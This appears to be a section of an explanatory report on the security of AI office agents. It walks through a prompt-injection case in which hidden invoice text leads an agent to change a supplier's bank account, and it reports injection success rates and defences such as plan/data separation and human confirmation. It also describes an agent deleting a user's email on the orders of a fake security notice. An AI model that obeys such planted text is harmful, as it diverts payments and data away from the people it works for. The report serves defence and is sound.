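Prompt injection differs from the agent's own mistakes because someone else is trying to take control of its work. A language model receives its user's request and the text on the screen as parts of the same input. It has no fully reliable way to keep the two apart, so it can treat a sentence in a document as an instruction.

Suppose the invoice for the 40 chairs contains a line that the clerk would overlook, instructing any software that processes the invoice to replace the supplier's bank account with another one. The agent reads the line, opens the supplier's record in the clerk's session and changes the account. Then it enters the invoice correctly. The amount matches the order and the purchase is real, so the manager approves it, and the finance department sends the payment to the new account instead of the supplier's.

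None of the checks on the digits would catch this, because every digit on the invoice is right. The narrow API key would stop it, and so would an ERP account that can't edit suppliers. The finance department could also catch it by calling the supplier, on the number already on file, about any change of bank details. Many companies already do this because fraudsters were sending false bank details long before there were agents.

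Willison describes a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to send information out. An agent with all three can be tricked into leaking the data. An office agent that can open the ERP, read suppliers' invoices and send email has all three. Taking away one of them limits the damage even if the agent acts on the hidden text. For instance, a person could send all outgoing email. That wouldn't prevent the changed bank account, though, because that attack doesn't require sending anything out.

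### How often agents obey hidden text

*OS-Harm* (2025) measured this for agents that operate a whole desktop rather than just a browser. Its 150 tasks cover deliberate misuse by the user, prompt injection, and harmful behaviour that nobody asked for. The models tested, including o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed basic prompt injections about 20% of the time. When users made harmful requests, the models behaved unsafely in up to 70% of cases.

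Attacks that succeed 20% of the time can do real damage even if they are rare. A company that processes 500 invoices a month handles 6,000 a year. If one in 1,000 contained hostile text, the company would face six attacks a year, and at least one would probably succeed.

Training and other defences help, but only partly. In OpenAI's tests of Operator, 62% of prompt injections succeeded when the model had no protection. A warning in the model's instructions reduced this to 47%, and the rate for the final, specially trained version was 23%. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that new safeguards for an agent that works in the Chrome browser reduced the success rate of attacks from 23.6% to 11.2% in 123 test cases. One attack was an email that posed as a security notice and told the agent to delete the user's messages. Before the new safeguards, the agent did so without asking.

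Results from 2026 show that models are particularly vulnerable to attack when they work through a screen. In February, Anthropic published test results for Claude Opus 4.6 in the model's system card. In a coding environment, no attack succeeded, even with 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Extra safeguards reduced the success rate over 200 attempts to 57.1%.

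If the attempts were independent, at least one of 200 would almost certainly succeed at a rate of 17.8% per attempt. The lower figure suggests that the model resists some attacks every time and is vulnerable to others. An attacker who can send a company only one invoice will usually fail, but one who can keep sending them has a good chance of finding an attack that works.

Anthropic has since released stronger models, which may well resist more of these attacks. The older figures still show why a company shouldn't rely on the model alone, since even a 1% failure rate is too high for an agent that can redirect payments.

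#### What better protection costs

The easiest defence is to keep the agent away from sensitive sites and apps. Anthropic, for example, blocked its Chrome agent from financial websites by default. This works well, but it stops the agent from doing much of the work for a company that wants help with its accounts.

Other defences change how the agent works. Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, split the work between two models. The first model sees only the user's request and writes a plan. The second reads untrusted documents and extracts values from them, but it can't take any actions. A conventional program carries out the plan, keeps track of where each value came from, and blocks uses that break the company's rules. For the chairs, the plan might be:

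1. Extract the number, date and amounts from the invoice.
2. Find the order in the ERP.
3. Create an invoice entry with those values.

The hidden line can't add a fourth step, because the model that reads it doesn't write the plan. The line could still lead to a wrong value, such as a false amount, so the company also needs the comparison with the order. With this design, the agent completed 77% of the tasks in a benchmark of tool use, compared with 84% without it, which is a modest loss for a firm guarantee that hidden text can't add steps.

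The design is harder to apply to a screen, because an agent normally looks at the latest screenshot before deciding on each click. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) gets around this by planning all the steps in advance, with alternatives for what might appear on the screen. These agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld. A hostile page could still push the agent towards the wrong planned alternative.

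An ERP form may suit this method better than OSWorld does. The form hardly changes between invoices, so a plan with a few alternatives could cover nearly every invoice. Ordering from an unfamiliar mini-program would be much harder to plan.

### What Tencent has published about safeguards

Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026) reports that Tencent filtered out material on developing exploits, reverse engineering and penetration testing from Hy4's training data, and used defensive material instead. Tencent's testers found no sign that Hy4 increased the risk of hacking, and concluded that it couldn't make harmful biological experiments much easier, according to InternetUA's *Китайські техногіганти «роззброюють» ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Reuters' reporting.

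These safeguards address people who want to use Hy4 to cause harm. They do little to protect a clerk whose agent has read an invoice containing hostile instructions, because the agent needs no hacking skills to change a bank account in an ERP. It only has to fill in a form, which its training makes it good at.

The system card would be the natural place for Tencent to report how Hy4 responds to hostile text, but TechNode's article on the release mentions the card without giving any results for computer use. A company that wants to use Hy4 on its accounts should look for how often prompt injections succeed when the agent operates a screen, since a low rate in chat or coding would be weak evidence of safety there. The company can also put harmless test instructions into copies of its own documents and see whether the agent follows them.

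Tencent's products add some controls of their own. In the June tests of WeChat AI, the user confirmed each message and payment, two of the actions where a mistake is hardest to undo. The tests don't show whether Tencent has since relaxed this rule for small orders or regular purchases.

Since 29 October, WorkBuddy users have been able to supervise the agent from a phone, watching the computer's screen live and taking over when a task goes wrong or needs authorisation, according to Wu (2026) in *Tencent’s WorkBuddy adds remote control*. Only one authenticated phone can connect to a computer at a time, over an encrypted channel, and WorkBuddy doesn't record the footage or what the user types. This protects privacy, but leaves no footage to help anyone work out later what happened. An agent that enters invoices needs tiered permissions and audit logs, which Tencent has promised companies in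 later versions.

Watching the agent also has limits. Hardly anyone will follow 20 steps on a phone for each of 500 invoices, and changing a bank account takes only a few seconds. Remote control is more useful when the agent stops on its own and asks for help.

Tencent has also had agents go where they shouldn't. In October, it disclosed that agents it used to test other companies' models had searched for information on Amap, Alibaba's map service, while browsing the web. InternetUA reports that Tencent found no evidence of deliberate targeting and said its own Hunyuan models weren't responsible. Tencent promised to control agents' internet access more tightly and monitor them more closely. A company can apply the same controls to an invoice agent, which rarely needs to visit more than a few addresses.

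### Who can enforce safeguards on open weights

When Hy4 runs in WorkBuddy, Tencent can require confirmation before a payment, block a newly discovered attack or close an abusive account. These controls are in the harness and on Tencent's servers, so they don't come with the downloaded weights. Anyone who runs Hy4 in their own harness decides whether to require confirmation before a payment.

The weights contain whatever the model learned in training, including its tendency to refuse some requests. Users can change this by retraining the model, and Tencent supplies resources for retraining along with the weights. With these, a company could make Hy4 more resistant to hostile text, or someone else could remove its refusals. Filtering the training data is harder to reverse because a user would have to teach the model the missing skills, though a determined group could do that. Tencent can publish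 a safer version later but can't make anyone switch to it.

Because Hy4's weights are open, an attacker can practise on a private copy without Tencent noticing, then use whatever works against companies that run the same model. Those companies can test their own copies just as freely, so a large company with a security team may benefit on balance. A small firm that downloads the model and connects it to its accounts takes on the security work that Tencent does for WorkBuddy's users, and may not realise it.

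Shen (2026), in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reported in July that policy analysts thought China might soon change its approach to such models. Tencent still released Hy4's weights in November.

### The Chinese rules

The document that deals most directly with agents is guidance from 8 May 2026. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reports that the Cyberspace Administration, the national planning commission and the industry ministry issued it jointly. It is meant to promote agents as well as standardise their use, and is not a law. PolicyCN's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* notes that the State Council's 2026 legislative plan also called for faster work on AI legislation.

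The binding duties for an invoice agent come mainly from the Personal Information Protection Law, which has applied since November 2021. A screenshot with a customer's name and phone number contains personal information, so a company needs consent or another legal basis to process it. Financial accounts count as sensitive information, which requires a specific purpose, strict protection and an impact assessment beforehand. A company that has an outside provider process its screenshots must agree on the purpose and method with that provider and supervise the work. The maximum fine for serious violations is 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover.

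The law exempts what individuals do for personal or household purposes. This exemption probably covers someone who asks an agent to summarise a family chat, but it doesn't cover an employer whose agent reads a work group's messages. The other members haven't consented to this just by being in the group, so the employer needs its own legal basis for processing what they wrote.

Since 15 July 2026, binding rules in China have regulated services that imitate human personalities for sustained emotional interaction. These rules largely do not apply to office agents. China Money Network's *China’s New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026) reports that they exclude workplace assistants and customer-service bots.

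China also has its first national standard for connecting agents, described in June in *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026). Giving an agent its own identity would help with the problem of the clerk's session, because other software could distinguish the agent from the person. But the software has to check that identity, and an old ERP that supports only user names and passwords can't.

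The industry has also made voluntary promises. TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026) reports that in July the China Internet Association released a pact on personal information in agents. On 4 November, the day Hy4 came out, Tencent, Huawei, Alibaba, Xiaomi and others launched a broader convention, led by a research institute under the industry ministry. Its 20 founding organisations committed to eight measures, including better security, protection of users' data and agents that work across different companies' systems, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026). The commitment to cross-company agents could eventually matter to WeChat, where Tencent still decides which outside agents get in.
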